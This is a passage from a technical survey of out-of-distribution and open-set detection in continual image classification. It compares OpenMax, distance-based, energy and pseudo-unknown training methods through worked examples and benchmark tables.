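Bendale and Boult built their nearest non-outlier method on this idea. It first applies a learned linear map A to the features, then computes for each class

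f_c(x) = Z · (1 − ‖Aφ(x) − Aμ_c‖ / r)

and rejects the input if no f_c(x) is positive. Here r is the fixed radius, and Z is one divided by the volume of a ball of that radius. Bendale and Boult included it to make f_c integrate to one. With m dimensions that would take a constant m + 1 times larger, but Z is the same for every class and does not affect any decision.

Suppose the cat average is at (0, 0), the dog average is at (4, 0), and r is 3. A bird photograph at (2, 4) is 4.5 from both averages, so the method rejects it. After learning birds, with an average at (2, 5), the method labels the same photograph "bird". It also gives that label to a motorbike photograph at (3, 7), which it rejected before, because the photograph is 2.2 from the bird average. With a fixed radius, each new class adds a ball to the accepted region and never removes any of it.

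Learning the map took 15 hours with 50 initial classes and 22 hours with 200, and the map stays fixed afterwards. Starting with 200 classes gave better results, so the method depends on how well a map learned from the first classes works for later ones. Bendale and Boult left updating the map to future work.

A plain distance treats all directions alike. The Mahalanobis distance allows for the fact that features vary more in some directions than in others:

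S_Mah(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how features vary around their class average, and all classes usually share one matrix. Suppose the variance is 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. An input 2 units from the average then has a squared distance of 1 if it lies along the first axis and 16 if it lies along the second. If the features never change, a developer can update Σ without old images by averaging the old matrix with the new task's, weighting each by its number of examples. The distance measure in GHOST describes the variation more simply, with a separate standard deviation for each feature in each class.

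Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about the shape of a class. Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, averaged the distances to the k = 5 nearest training examples x_i:

S_kNN(x) = −(1/k) Σ_i ‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖

Nearest-neighbour distance scores require stored examples, and storing fewer of them changes the score. If cat examples lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, a new cat at 2.1 is 0.1 from its nearest neighbour. If a replay buffer keeps only the examples at 0 and 4, the distance becomes 1.9. Inputs from old classes with few stored examples therefore look less familiar than inputs from a new class with all its examples stored, even if the network has forgotten nothing.

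### OpenMax and the tail of the distances

Classes differ in how widely their examples spread, so a single radius may be too tight for one and too loose for another. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, addressed this with OpenMax, which replaces the softmax layer. OpenMax relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. For each class, it averages the logit vectors of the correctly classified training images and measures each image's distance d from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances, 20 per class in the main experiment:

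F_c(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_c) / λ_c)^κ_c) for d > τ_c, and 0 otherwise

The three fitted parameters are a starting point τ_c, a scale λ_c and a shape κ_c. F_c(d) is close to zero at ordinary distances and approaches one beyond the most distant training images.

At test time, OpenMax takes the α classes with the highest logits and multiplies the i-th of these logits by

ω_i = 1 − ((α − i) / α) · F_i(d_i)

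It adds up the amounts removed to make a logit for "unknown", then applies softmax to all K + 1 logits. The input is rejected if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is too low. (The published pseudocode has 1 − F_i in place of F_i. That would penalise the inputs closest to the average, contrary to the paper's own explanation.)

Input A has logits of 9 for cat, 5 for dog and 4 for bird, and α is 3. If A is far from all three averages, with F equal to 0.9 for cat and 1 for dog and bird, the revised logits are 3.6, 3.3 and 4.0, the unknown logit is 7.1, and "unknown" gets a probability of 0.91. If A is instead close to the cat average, with F equal to 0.05 for cat, "cat" gets a probability of 0.985. Softmax on the original logits gives "cat" 0.976 in both cases.

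Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network with 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its F1 score was 4.3% higher than that of the best softmax threshold. But half of the unknown images were "fooling" images, artificial patterns made to produce high confidence, which OpenMax handles especially well. OpenMax often failed to reject close relatives of known classes, such as another kind of shark. Bendale and Boult also suggest choosing its settings with a sample of unknown images, so a developer without any would need another method.

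Using logits as features causes a further difficulty when classes arrive in sequence. If the first task covers cats and dogs, the average cat vector has two entries. When birds are added, it needs a third entry, the average bird logit for cat photographs, which a developer cannot compute without cat photographs.

### When stored statistics go out of date

The storage requirements differ by several orders of magnitude. The last column assumes 100 classes, 2,048 features and 50,000 training examples:

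| Score | Kept from earlier tasks | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, entropy, maximum logit, energy, ODIN | nothing | 0 |
| OpenMax on logits | an average and three Weibull parameters per class | 10,300 |
| Distance to class averages | an average per class | 204,800 |
| GHOST | an average and standard deviations per class | 409,600 |
| Mahalanobis | an average per class and one covariance matrix | 2.3 million |
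| Nearest neighbours | the features of every example | 102 million |

Stored statistics can become outdated, which is often a bigger problem than size. They describe the features of the network that produced them, and training on a new task changes that network. In the earlier example, suppose that training on birds moves the centre of the cat features from (0, 0) to (0, 4), while the stored cat average stays at (0, 0). A typical cat is now 4 units from the cat average, outside the radius of 3, but only 2.2 from the bird average, so the method labels it "bird". If the features had moved to (0, −4) instead, the method would have rejected the cat as unknown. In either case, it would accept an unknown input that lands near (0, 0) as a cat.

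An outdated covariance matrix can cause errors even if the averages are right. If the two variances of 4 and 0.25 swap axes, an ordinary cat 2 units from the average along the second axis should get a squared distance of 1, but the old matrix gives 16. Similarly, if the features stretch so that all distances double, ordinary cats fall in the tail of the old Weibull fit.

Stored feature statistics can go out of date without any forgetting in the usual sense. If training rotates all the features and rotates the final layer's weights to match, every logit stays the same, and so do accuracy and all the scores computed from logits. But the stored averages no longer match the rotated features, and a developer who checks only accuracy would miss this.

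Scores computed from outputs do not use class statistics that could go out of date, but their values still change with the network, so a stored threshold can go out of date. For the other scores, developers can freeze the features, as the nearest non-outlier method does, or keep old images instead of old features and pass them through the new network after each task. A small buffer of images is enough to estimate rough averages but not a full covariance matrix. With 2,048 features and fewer than 2,048 examples, the matrix has no inverse unless the developer adjusts it, for instance by shrinking it towards a simpler one.

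### One model for rejection and replay

A third remedy is to generate old examples. In *Unified Probabilistic Deep Continual Learning through Generative Replay and Open Set Recognition*, Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2022) trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short latent vector and reconstructs the image from it. Training also pushes the latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution, so decoding a random draw from that distribution gives a new image. A linear classifier predicts the class from the same latent vector.

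After each task, their method computes the average latent vector of each class and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances from it, much as in OpenMax. The outlier probability of a latent vector v is the smallest value over the known classes:

ω(v) = min_c F_c(d(v, v̄_c))

Here v̄_c is the class average and d is the cosine distance, which compares directions. The method uses ω in two ways:

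- For a test image, it computes the latent vector and answers "unknown" if ω exceeds a threshold.
- For replay, it draws random latent vectors, discards those with ω above 0.01, and decodes the rest into images of old classes. The previous classifier labels them, and the network trains on them alongside the new task.

The filter helps because the classes do not fill the normal distribution evenly. A sample drawn from the gap between two classes decodes into an ambiguous image, and training on such images makes the next round of generated images worse. On handwritten digits that arrived two classes at a time, final accuracy was 87.3% with the filter and 60.9% for a comparable autoencoder without it. On pictures of clothing, the gain was much smaller, from 62.7% to 66.1%, while training on all the data together reached 87.4%.

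ω also detected unknown inputs well. For a model trained on the clothing pictures, with a threshold that accepted 95% of known validation images, ω rejected 94.8% to 96.8% of the inputs from each of six other datasets. Using the entropy of the same model's predictions instead rejected 37.9% to 66.9%, and OpenMax on a separate classifier rejected 71.8% to 96.2%.

However, Mundt and colleagues ran the two experiments separately. The detection test used models trained on a whole dataset at once, so it does not show how well ω rejects unknown classes after several tasks. Its unknowns also came from other datasets, which usually makes detection easier. Refitting keeps the statistics matched to the current network, but for old classes it relies on generated images. If those images drift from real cats, the fitted cat region will drift with them.

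### How the scores compare when the classes stay fixed

The 2026 comparison by van den Bergh and colleagues gives a baseline without any sequence of tasks. They trained networks from scratch on known classes only and then applied five scores to the same networks. The first two columns use four known classes of small photographs, with 10 or 50 unknown classes. The others use ImageNet, with known and unknown classes that become more alike from test 1 to test 3. All values are AUROC:

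| Score | Small, 10 unknown | Small, 50 unknown | ImageNet 1 | ImageNet 2 | ImageNet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax maximum | 93.7% | 91.6% | 95.3% | 80.1% | 86.4% |
| Maximum logit | 96.6% | 94.5% | 98.5% | 87.8% | 87.7% |
| OpenMax | 94.5% | 92.7% | 98.7% | 83.4% | 86.4% |
| PostMax | 94.7% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| GHOST | 95.1% | 91.8% | 99.1% | 88.9% | 88.6% |

The maximum logit is a strong default for a continual learner because it stores nothing, scored best on the small photographs, and came within 1.1 points of the best score on ImageNet. GHOST did slightly better on ImageNet, but it needs an average and standard deviations for every class, which would have to be updated as the network changes. OpenMax also needs statistics for every class, and it did not clearly beat the maximum logit in any test.

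The ranking of the scores can again change at a low FPR. In the third ImageNet test, at an FPR of 1%, the softmax maximum accepted and correctly classified 21.4% of known images, compared with 20.1% for GHOST and 14.6% for the maximum logit.

Bhatti and colleagues compared the scores that this study left out of its main tables. In a small university class project, they used frozen pretrained networks, with six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown. The AUROC values were:

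| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax maximum | 60.1% | 65.7% | 84.5% |
| Energy | 64.6% | 70.6% | 87.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 48.1% | 49.1% | 87.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 52.6% | 50.9% | 88.0% |

On the first two networks, the distance scores were close to chance, either slightly above or slightly below it. On CLIP they were the best by a small margin. Bhatti and colleagues suggest that this is because CLIP's features form tighter groups, which distance scores need. The choice of network mattered far more than the choice of score. Moving from ResNet-50 to CLIP raised the AUROC of the energy score by 23 points, while the four scores on CLIP differed by less than 4 points.

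## What does learning in sequence do to detection?

Training on a new task tends to lower the familiarity scores of inputs from older classes. It also tends to raise the scores of unknown inputs, because the model increasingly misclassifies them as the classes it learned last. The two sets of scores then overlap more, so every threshold either rejects more known inputs or accepts more unknown ones.

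### Why the scores move

For one image, the gradient of the training loss, −log p(y | x), with respect to each logit is p(y | x) − 1 for the correct class y and p(c | x) for every other class c, so each training step raises the correct logit and lowers the rest. If the network trains only on birds, every photograph raises the bird logit and lowers the cat and dog logits. Because the same parameters also process other images, a photograph of a cat may then produce a lower cat logit, and a photograph of a motorbike may produce a higher bird logit. Researchers call this tendency to favour the newest classes recency bias.

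A replay buffer counteracts this with photographs of old classes, but usually very few. In the ten-task CIFAR-100 tests by Miao and colleagues, the buffer held 2,000 images, so at the last task each of the 90 old classes had about 22 training images, while each new class had 500. Replay also does little to preserve the absolute level of the scores, because the loss depends only on differences between logits. For a photograph of a cat, replay can keep the cat logit above the bird logit while both fall.

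Suppose that after the first task four cats have maximum logits of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and four unknown motorbikes have 5, 4, 3 and 2. The AUROC for separating cats from motorbikes is 1. Training on birds then lowers each cat's score by 3 and raises each motorbike's by 1, so both groups score 6, 5, 4 and 3. The AUROC for cats is now 0.5, although the model may still label every cat correctly. A threshold of 6, which accepted all four cats before, now rejects three of them. If four birds score 10, 9, 8 and 7, the AUROC is 1 for birds and 0.75 for cats and birds together.

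In *TOOD*, ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026) measured a shift of this kind. They trained iCaRL on CIFAR-10 in five tasks. iCaRL replays stored images and also trains the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs. The mean energy score of images from the first task fell from about 18 to about 6, while unknown images scored around 6 to 8. The AUROC for the first task dropped by 35 points even though accuracy on that task stayed high. In three other learners, the scores of known images also fell towards those of unknown images.

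Softmax probabilities can show the same pattern. Miao and colleagues found that iCaRL was less confident about images from old classes than about many images from outside datasets. It was also more confident when it assigned outside images to new classes than to old ones.

Scores based on distances between features have another problem, which ElAraby and colleagues call manifold crowding. As the model learns new classes, their features fill empty space, so unknown inputs end up closer to some known class. Over five CIFAR-10 tasks, the median distance from an unknown input to its nearest known neighbour fell by about 28%, while the features of old classes moved little. Some crowding would probably occur even if the network learned all ten classes at once, because ten classes leave less empty space than two.

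The distinction affects what a developer can repair. ElAraby and colleagues produced each problem separately in an artificial test with 16 clusters of points on a sphere and unknowns at its centre. Adjusting the scores task by task recovered up to 5.1 points of AUROC when only the level of the logits had shifted, but it could not restore the separation when the classes crowded together.

### Detection on recent and earlier tasks

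Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Novelty Detection*, studied how detection changes over a whole sequence. After each task they divided the test images into three sets:

- In: images from any task so far that the model classifies correctly.
- Out: images from classes that the model will only learn later.
- Forgotten: images from earlier tasks that the model classified correctly just after learning them but now gets wrong.

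Images that the model never classified correctly belong to none of the sets. The AUROC for In against Out therefore includes known images only if the model still classifies them correctly, which probably makes detection look better than it would on all known images. If this AUROC falls, detection has become worse even for images that the model has not forgotten.

The experiments used two sequences of tasks. The first split TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, into ten tasks of 20 classes. The second had eight tasks, each a separate dataset: flowers, scenes, birds, cars, aircraft, human actions, letters and house numbers.

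Aljundi and colleagues trained some models with a separate output layer for each task, which requires the task identity at test time. They trained these with plain fine-tuning, which has no mechanism to prevent forgetting; Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks; or Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which trains the new network to reproduce the previous network's outputs. On TinyImageNet they also tested models with one shared output layer, as class-incremental learning requires, and a buffer of 25 or 50 images per class. These used either experience replay (ER), which mixes the stored images into training, or SSIL, which computes a separate softmax for each task during training.

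The detectors were the softmax maximum, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and a variational autoencoder. Aljundi and colleagues tuned the detectors' settings using CIFAR-10 images as stand-ins for unknowns, so the tests relied partly on outside examples.

On TinyImageNet with separate output layers, MAS and LwF, which protect old classes, made detection with the softmax score better on earlier tasks but somewhat worse on the most recent task than fine-tuning did. At the last test, AUROC for earlier tasks was 64% with fine-tuning, 75% with MAS and 77% with LwF. For the most recent task, it was 80%, 74% and 77%, respectively.

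The averages over the whole sequence include the shared output layer. For these figures, Aljundi and colleagues retrained the models without a constant term in the output layer:

| Learner | Output layer | AUROC, earlier tasks | AUROC, latest task | AUROC, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | separate | 66.1% | 81.6% | 71.0% |
| MAS | separate | 78.1% | 76.7% | 78.2% |
| LwF | separate | 79.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
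| ER, 25 images per class | shared | 78.4% | 70.5% | 76.6% |
| ER, 50 images per class | shared | 80.1% | 69.8% | 77.8% |
| SSIL, 25 images per class | shared | 77.6% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| SSIL, 50 images per class | shared | 78.1% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

With ER, detection was better on earlier tasks than on the latest one, which seems to contradict recency bias. Two features of the test probably explain much of this. The shared-layer models had a normalised output layer, which Aljundi and colleagues introduced because the weights of old and new classes had become unbalanced. The In set also leaves out old images that the model now gets wrong, so the remaining ones are likely to be those it recognises most confidently. AUROC for earlier tasks still declined as the sequence went on, but more slowly with a larger buffer.

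In most settings, AUROC was higher for the first task than for the second or third, so a class's age alone did not determine how well the model recognised it. Aljundi and colleagues suggest that the first task benefits because the network learns it without having to protect what it learned from earlier tasks.

They also found that known images had clearly longer feature vectors than unknown ones after the first task, but this difference disappeared later in the sequence. Shorter vectors produce lower logits, so the loss of this difference may partly explain why scores from the output layer get worse.

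The softmax maximum was the best detector overall. ODIN did well within each task of the eight-dataset sequence but fell behind when images from all tasks were ranked together, because its scores depended heavily on which output layer produced them. The Mahalanobis distance relied on averages and covariances from earlier networks, and with SSIL it was close to chance on TinyImageNet. The autoencoder also forgot, and by the end of the eight-dataset sequence it no longer recognised actions, letters or house numbers as new.

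### Where forgotten inputs end up

A forgotten cat could look familiar to the model, unfamiliar, or somewhere in between. The AUROC between two groups of inputs can show which. The table uses the softmax score from the last test that still had unknown classes:

| Sequence and learner | Correct input outscores forgotten one | Forgotten input outscores unknown one |
|---|---|---|
| Eight datasets, fine-tuning | 72% | 69% |
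| Eight datasets, MAS | 85% | 90% |
| TinyImageNet, fine-tuning | 69% | 45% |
| TinyImageNet, MAS | 86% | 38% |
| TinyImageNet, ER with 25 images per class | 74% | 51% |

When the unknowns came from a different dataset, forgotten inputs usually scored between correctly classified and unknown ones. On TinyImageNet, where all classes come from the same source, forgotten inputs scored as about as unfamiliar as unknown ones, and often more unfamiliar with MAS.

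Rejecting an image of a cat may be reasonable if the model has forgotten that class, since it would otherwise have mislabelled the image. The problem comes later, when people label the rejected inputs to teach the model new classes and find that many belong to old ones. Aljundi and colleagues propose using the forgotten inputs to restore what the model has lost, but on TinyImageNet none of their detectors could reliably distinguish them from unknowns.

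### Classification and detection decline differently

Miao and colleagues compared four class-incremental learners, each with 15 detectors. Besides iCaRL, they tested BiC and WA, which correct the output layer's bias toward new classes, and FOSTER, which adds parameters for each new task. Nine of the detectors computed a score from the finished model, and the other six trained an extra classifier on its frozen features. Neither kind changed the model, so no detector affected its accuracy.

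The known classes came from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, in ten tasks each. Each had six outside datasets as unknowns. For ImageNet-1K these included photographs of plants and other species as well as textures and handwritten digits. The averages below cover all detectors, including BER, a training method that the benchmark introduced:

| Learner | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | ImageNet-1K AUROC | ImageNet-1K FPR95 |
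|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 60.1% | 70.3% | 83.9% | 65.9% | 90.3% |
| BiC | 61.7% | 69.2% | 81.9% | 69.4% | 88.8% |
| WA | 65.9% | 72.9% | 81.5% | 67.0% | 90.4% |
| FOSTER | 66.0% | 74.7% | 78.2% | 68.9% | 89.5% |

These results are poor. A score with no information about familiarity would have an FPR95 of 95%, and the ImageNet-1K averages are only about five points better.

More accurate classifiers were not always better at detection. On CIFAR-100, the two most accurate learners also had the highest AUROC, but BiC was more accurate than iCaRL and had a lower AUROC. On ImageNet-1K, WA classified 52.2% of images correctly and BiC 49.6%, but BiC's AUROC was 2.4 points higher.

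Splitting the same classes into more tasks generally made detection worse. On ImageNet-1K, going from five tasks to twenty lowered the average AUROC by 5 to 8 points, depending on the learner. On CIFAR-100, the drop was between 1 and 4 points. Miao and colleagues also found that four detectors did worse with iCaRL than with a model trained on all the data together, so the growing number of classes cannot be the only cause.

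Detection with iCaRL dropped quickly over the first few tasks and then levelled off, while accuracy kept falling. Miao and colleagues conclude that forgetting is more persistent in classification. But accuracy tends to fall as classes are added even without forgetting, because the accuracy of random guessing drops from 10% with ten classes to 1% with a hundred. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 50% regardless of the number of classes, so the comparison is not quite even.

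Udayangani and colleagues found a higher FPR for older tasks than for newer ones on ImageNet-R, a dataset of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of everyday objects. The main network was pretrained and frozen, so changes in its weights cannot explain the difference. The bias must have come from the parts that continued to learn, which were the classifier and the prompts, small sets of added inputs that adapt the network to each task.

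This result differs from that of Aljundi and colleagues, who reported an advantage for the first task. In their TinyImageNet tests, the first task shaped the whole network, whereas a frozen pretrained network gives no task that advantage. Udayangani and colleagues also counted old images that the model now misclassifies, and such images tend to score low.

They found, too, that the best score can depend on the number of tasks. With an ordinary linear classifier, the AUROC after the last task was:

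| Score | Birds, 5 tasks | Birds, 10 tasks | Birds, 20 tasks | ImageNet-R, 5 tasks | ImageNet-R, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax maximum | 79.3% | 77.4% | 79.6% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| Entropy | 82.4% | 81.5% | 80.6% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Maximum logit | 84.2% | 80.9% | 78.1% | 87.4% | 84.2% |
| Energy | 83.8% | 79.9% | 73.4% | 87.3% | 82.1% |

The maximum logit was the best score with five tasks but fell behind both softmax scores with twenty. Drift in the level of the logits between tasks could explain this, since softmax ignores that level. The maximum logit is therefore a less safe default for a long sequence than for a fixed set of classes. The reversal does not always happen, however. In the twenty-task CIFAR-100 test by Miao and colleagues, which used replay and outside unknowns, energy with iCaRL stayed ahead of the softmax maximum, at 70.2% against 66.9%.

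The bird tests also show that classification can get much worse with little change in detection. Between five and twenty tasks, the linear classifier's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.7%, while the AUROC of its softmax score hardly changed.

ElAraby and colleagues argue from similar evidence that forgetting and the loss of detection have different causes. Across learners on CIFAR-10, feature change correlated strongly with the loss of accuracy (r = 0.88) but not significantly with the loss of AUROC (r = 0.37, p = 0.27). That p-value implies about eleven learners, so few that the true correlation with the loss of AUROC could lie anywhere between roughly −0.3 and 0.8. Changing features may therefore still contribute to the loss of detection. Better evidence for a separate cause comes from the direct measurements, in which scores fell while accuracy stayed stable.

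### Does a wider range of features help?

Training does little to make a network learn features that its current task does not require. If colour is enough to separate two classes, the network may not learn shape, and later fail to detect an unknown that differs only in shape. Xu and Kao (2025) tested this with simple coloured shapes and a small network in *Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open Set Recognition*.

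Xu and Kao compared two models. One learned to separate blue circles from red rectangles, which requires only colour. The other also learned red circles, so it needed shape as well. They measured how far the Mahalanobis distances of known images overlapped with those of five unknown classes, such as green rectangles and pink ellipses. The model with three classes separated known from unknown at least as well for every unknown class. However, it also had an extra class and 50% more training images, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of learning more varied features.

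Their evidence on forgetting is weaker. They taught both models a second task without any protection against forgetting, and accuracy on the old classes fell close to guessing. They compared the old and new features with a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. For the two classes both models had learned, the three-class model's features had changed less in three of four comparisons, but every similarity score was below 0.03. They took these measurements on white backgrounds, although the models had trained on black ones.

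Xu and Kao did not measure detection after the second task. Their experiment therefore supports the idea that varied features help a fixed model recognise unknowns, but it does not show that these features slow the decline in detection over a sequence of tasks. Xu and Kao acknowledge that their data are small and synthetic.

### From test sequences to real streams

The sequences in these studies are much tidier than the data a deployed model would receive. Labelled classes arrive in separate batches, usually of equal size, and each class arrives only once. In real use, cats might keep appearing while the model learns birds, which would act as replay and reduce the loss. But some classes might have only a few examples, which could increase it. The tests do not show which effect would be larger.

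The known classes also keep the same appearance throughout these tests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars that operate in different cities and weather. A model may reject a familiar kind of vehicle in snow because the model's scores have drifted or because the snow has changed the vehicle's appearance. Tests that keep appearance fixed cannot separate these two causes. Miao and colleagues list shifts within the known classes as future work.

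The benchmark by Miao and colleagues presents known and unknown inputs in a constant ratio, but not in equal numbers. Gupta and colleagues say the numbers are equal and criticise the benchmark as unrealistic. AUROC and FPR do not depend on the ratio, but this criticism does apply to the number of errors that users would see. If one input in a hundred is unknown, a model that catches every unknown and accepts 95% of known inputs still rejects about five known inputs for every unknown one.

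Unknown classes can also return many times before anyone labels them. *Exploring Open-world Continual Learning with Knowns-Unknowns Knowledge Transfer* (2025) argues that this repetition makes unknowns harder to tell from known classes. Tests that take their unknowns only from the next task cannot check this, because each class appears as an unknown in only one task and then becomes known.

In the full cycle of open-world recognition, the detector's decisions determine what the model learns next, because people label the inputs it rejects. In all these tests, the next task arrives regardless of those decisions, an assumption that Aljundi and colleagues state explicitly. If a deployed model mistakes most motorbikes for birds, few motorbike images will reach the labellers, and the model may never learn the class. Error rates measured on a fixed sequence of tasks do not include this effect.

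## What can stand in for unknown examples during training?

Ordinary training doesn't teach a classifier to give unknown inputs low scores, because the training data contains none. A developer without labelled unknowns can train on substitutes, but each kind rests on an assumption about real unknowns. Training on mixtures of known classes assumes that unknown inputs lie between those classes, and training on points sampled from the edge of a class assumes that they lie just outside it. Reserving part of the feature space assumes that unknown inputs will land there. Collecting unlabelled inputs assumes that many examples of an unknown class arrive before the model has to make predictions about that class.

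### Training the energy score directly

Several substitutes enter training through a loss that moves the familiarity score itself. Liu and colleagues designed one for the energy score S:

L_energy = mean of max(0, a − S(x))² over known inputs + mean of max(0, S(x) − b)² over outliers

A known input adds to the loss only if its score is below the margin a, and an outlier only if its score is above a smaller margin b. If a is 20 and b is 8, a cat that scores 15 adds (20 − 15)² = 25 and an outlier that scores 10 adds (10 − 8)² = 4. Unlike the usual classification loss, this one depends on the level of the logits, so it can counteract a drift in that level.

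Liu and colleagues used real outliers, which are more varied than artificial ones. They took a large collection of photographs from the web and removed every image that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 at once, the average FPR95 over six test sets fell from 73.6% to 47.6%, while the classification error rose from 24.0% to 24.6%.

### Mixing known classes

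Miao and colleagues adapted the loss to class-incremental learning in BER, short for "bi-directional energy regularization". Suppose a model knows cats and dogs and its second task teaches birds and fish. BER then works as follows:

1. The model first learns birds and fish in the ordinary way. BER freezes the whole network and adds a second classifier on top of its features.
2. BER blends pairs of images from different new classes, pixel by pixel: x̄ = βx_i + (1 − β)x_j, with β drawn at random between 0 and 1. These blends of birds and fish are the pseudo-unknowns. The loss pushes their scores below b and the scores of real birds and fish above a.
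3. BER also blends each stored image m of a cat or dog with a new image x: m̄ = λx + (1 − λ)m. These blends count as known, and the loss pushes their scores above a.
4. The second classifier trains for ten epochs on the usual classification loss plus 0.1 times the energy terms.
5. At test time, the second classifier supplies the energy score and the original one supplies the class.

The new-class blends are meant to stop the model from mistaking unknown inputs for the classes it learned most recently. The old-new blends are meant to raise the scores of old classes, which tend to fall. A replay buffer holds the most typical examples of each class, so Miao and colleagues do not make pseudo-unknowns from old images. They argue that blends of these examples would make the boundaries of old classes too tight.

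The loss printed in their paper has the opposite signs in step 2, so it would lower the scores of birds and fish and raise those of the blends. The signs given here match the stated purpose, the paper's own term for old classes and the original loss of Liu and colleagues. The margins also look swapped in both papers. The values that Miao and colleagues report make sense only as a = 27 and b = 5.

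If a task has only one new class, there are no pairs to blend, so step 2 would produce no pseudo-unknowns. Miao and colleagues also set λ to 0.002. If that is the weight in the formula, each old-new blend is 99.8% old image, and step 3 in effect raises the scores of stored images that are almost unchanged.

Miao and colleagues tested the two kinds of blend separately on CIFAR-100 with iCaRL. The AUROC values were:

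| Unknown images | Energy score, no blends | New-class blends | Old-new blends | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 70.7% | 71.3% | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| TinyImageNet (near) | 72.7% | 73.6% | 73.8% | 75.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 86.6% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 91.6% |
| House numbers | 62.6% | 65.6% | 64.7% | 67.5% |
| Textures | 56.2% | 59.7% | 59.3% | 62.6% |
| Places | 73.3% | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.9% |
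| Average | 70.4% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 74.2% |

The average gain was 2.2 points from the pseudo-unknowns, 1.6 from strengthening old classes and 3.8 from both, so the two gains almost exactly add up. Part of the benefit therefore doesn't come from imitating unknowns. The average FPR95 fell from 83.7% to 78.9%, which is still far too high for most uses.

BER had the highest average AUROC with all four learners in the benchmark, on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. But its lead over the best score that needs no extra training was never more than about two points, and with FOSTER on CIFAR-100 it was a quarter of a point.

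### Sampling the edges of feature clusters

Pseudo-unknowns can be points in feature space instead of images. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and samples points from its low-probability outer region. NPOS makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It selects training examples that lie far from their neighbours and samples new points around them. Both methods assume that a point just outside a known cluster is a good model of an unknown input.

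In the benchmark by Miao and colleagues, both methods trained a second classifier on frozen features, as BER does. On CIFAR-100 they had these AUROC values:

| Learner | Energy score | VOS | NPOS | BER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 70.4% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 74.2% |
| BiC | 69.8% | 66.7% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| WA | 73.0% | 68.5% | 74.3% | 76.8% |
| FOSTER | 75.8% | 74.6% | 75.9% | 76.4% |

VOS did worse than the plain energy score with the same three of the four learners on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, while NPOS did worse only with BiC on CIFAR-100. One possible reason is that the edge of a class is hard to find from the roughly 20 images that a buffer may hold for it. A point sampled outside those images may still lie well inside the real class, and training on it would then teach the model to reject real members of that class. VOS did better on FPR95, which was lower than with the energy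 score for three of the four learners on CIFAR-100 and for all four on ImageNet-1K, though in one case by only 0.1 points.

### Reserving room for later classes

A developer can also leave part of the feature space empty. Retentive angular representation learning (RARL), introduced by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) in *Evolving from Unknown to Known*, fixes a direction, or prototype, for every class in advance, including classes the model has not yet been taught. The K prototypes are as far apart as possible, so any two have a cosine of −1/(K − 1). Three prototypes are 120 degrees apart. With 512, the cosine is −1/511, so any two are almost at right angles.

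When a class arrives, the method activates one prototype m_c and trains the network to point the features of that class towards it:

p(c | x) = exp(η cos(m_c, φ(x))) / Σ_k exp(η cos(m_k, φ(x)))

Here η is a learned scale, and the sum covers only the active prototypes. Earlier methods with fixed prototypes also included the reserved ones, which pushes known features away from them. Yang and colleagues argue that this forces unknown inputs into the narrow gaps between known classes. Leaving the reserved prototypes out should let unknown inputs fall in the empty region, where a later task can learn them with little disruption to the old classes. However, the loss doesn't directly pull unknown inputs there, because training includes none.

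RARL also uses blends. Each "virtual" image is half one known image and half the average of images from the other classes in the batch. The virtual images of each class form a class of their own with a learned prototype, and the loss pushes real images away from it. This tightens the real classes. The total loss is

L = L_ce + L_V + 0.01 L_VII + λ_dis L_dis

where L_ce classifies real images, L_V classifies virtual ones, L_VII separates the two, and L_dis penalises changes in the direction of the features from one task to the next.

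The method corrects for imbalance in two places. L_VII pulls each virtual image towards one prototype and pushes it away from many, so the method replaces each cosine with (cos θ − a)/(1 − a), where a is learned. If a is 0.2, a cosine of 0.6 becomes 0.5, which strengthens the pull towards the right prototype and weakens the push from the wrong ones. The main loss uses a similar reduction for old classes to strengthen training on them, because the buffer holds only 20 images per class.

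In the tests, the first task taught 20 classes of CIFAR-100 or 50 to 60 classes of TinyImageNet, and the unknowns always came from the next task. The strongest competitor overall was LUCIR, a class-incremental learner that also compares features by angle. Averaged over all steps, the results were:

| Test | Accuracy, LUCIR | Accuracy, RARL | AUROC, LUCIR | AUROC, RARL | OSCR, LUCIR | OSCR, RARL |
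|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | 57.2% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 66.8% | 44.6% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 4 steps | 66.6% | 70.6% | 68.5% | 68.8% | 52.8% | 54.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 10 steps | 47.6% | 52.9% | 64.8% | 65.5% | 39.1% | 42.7% |
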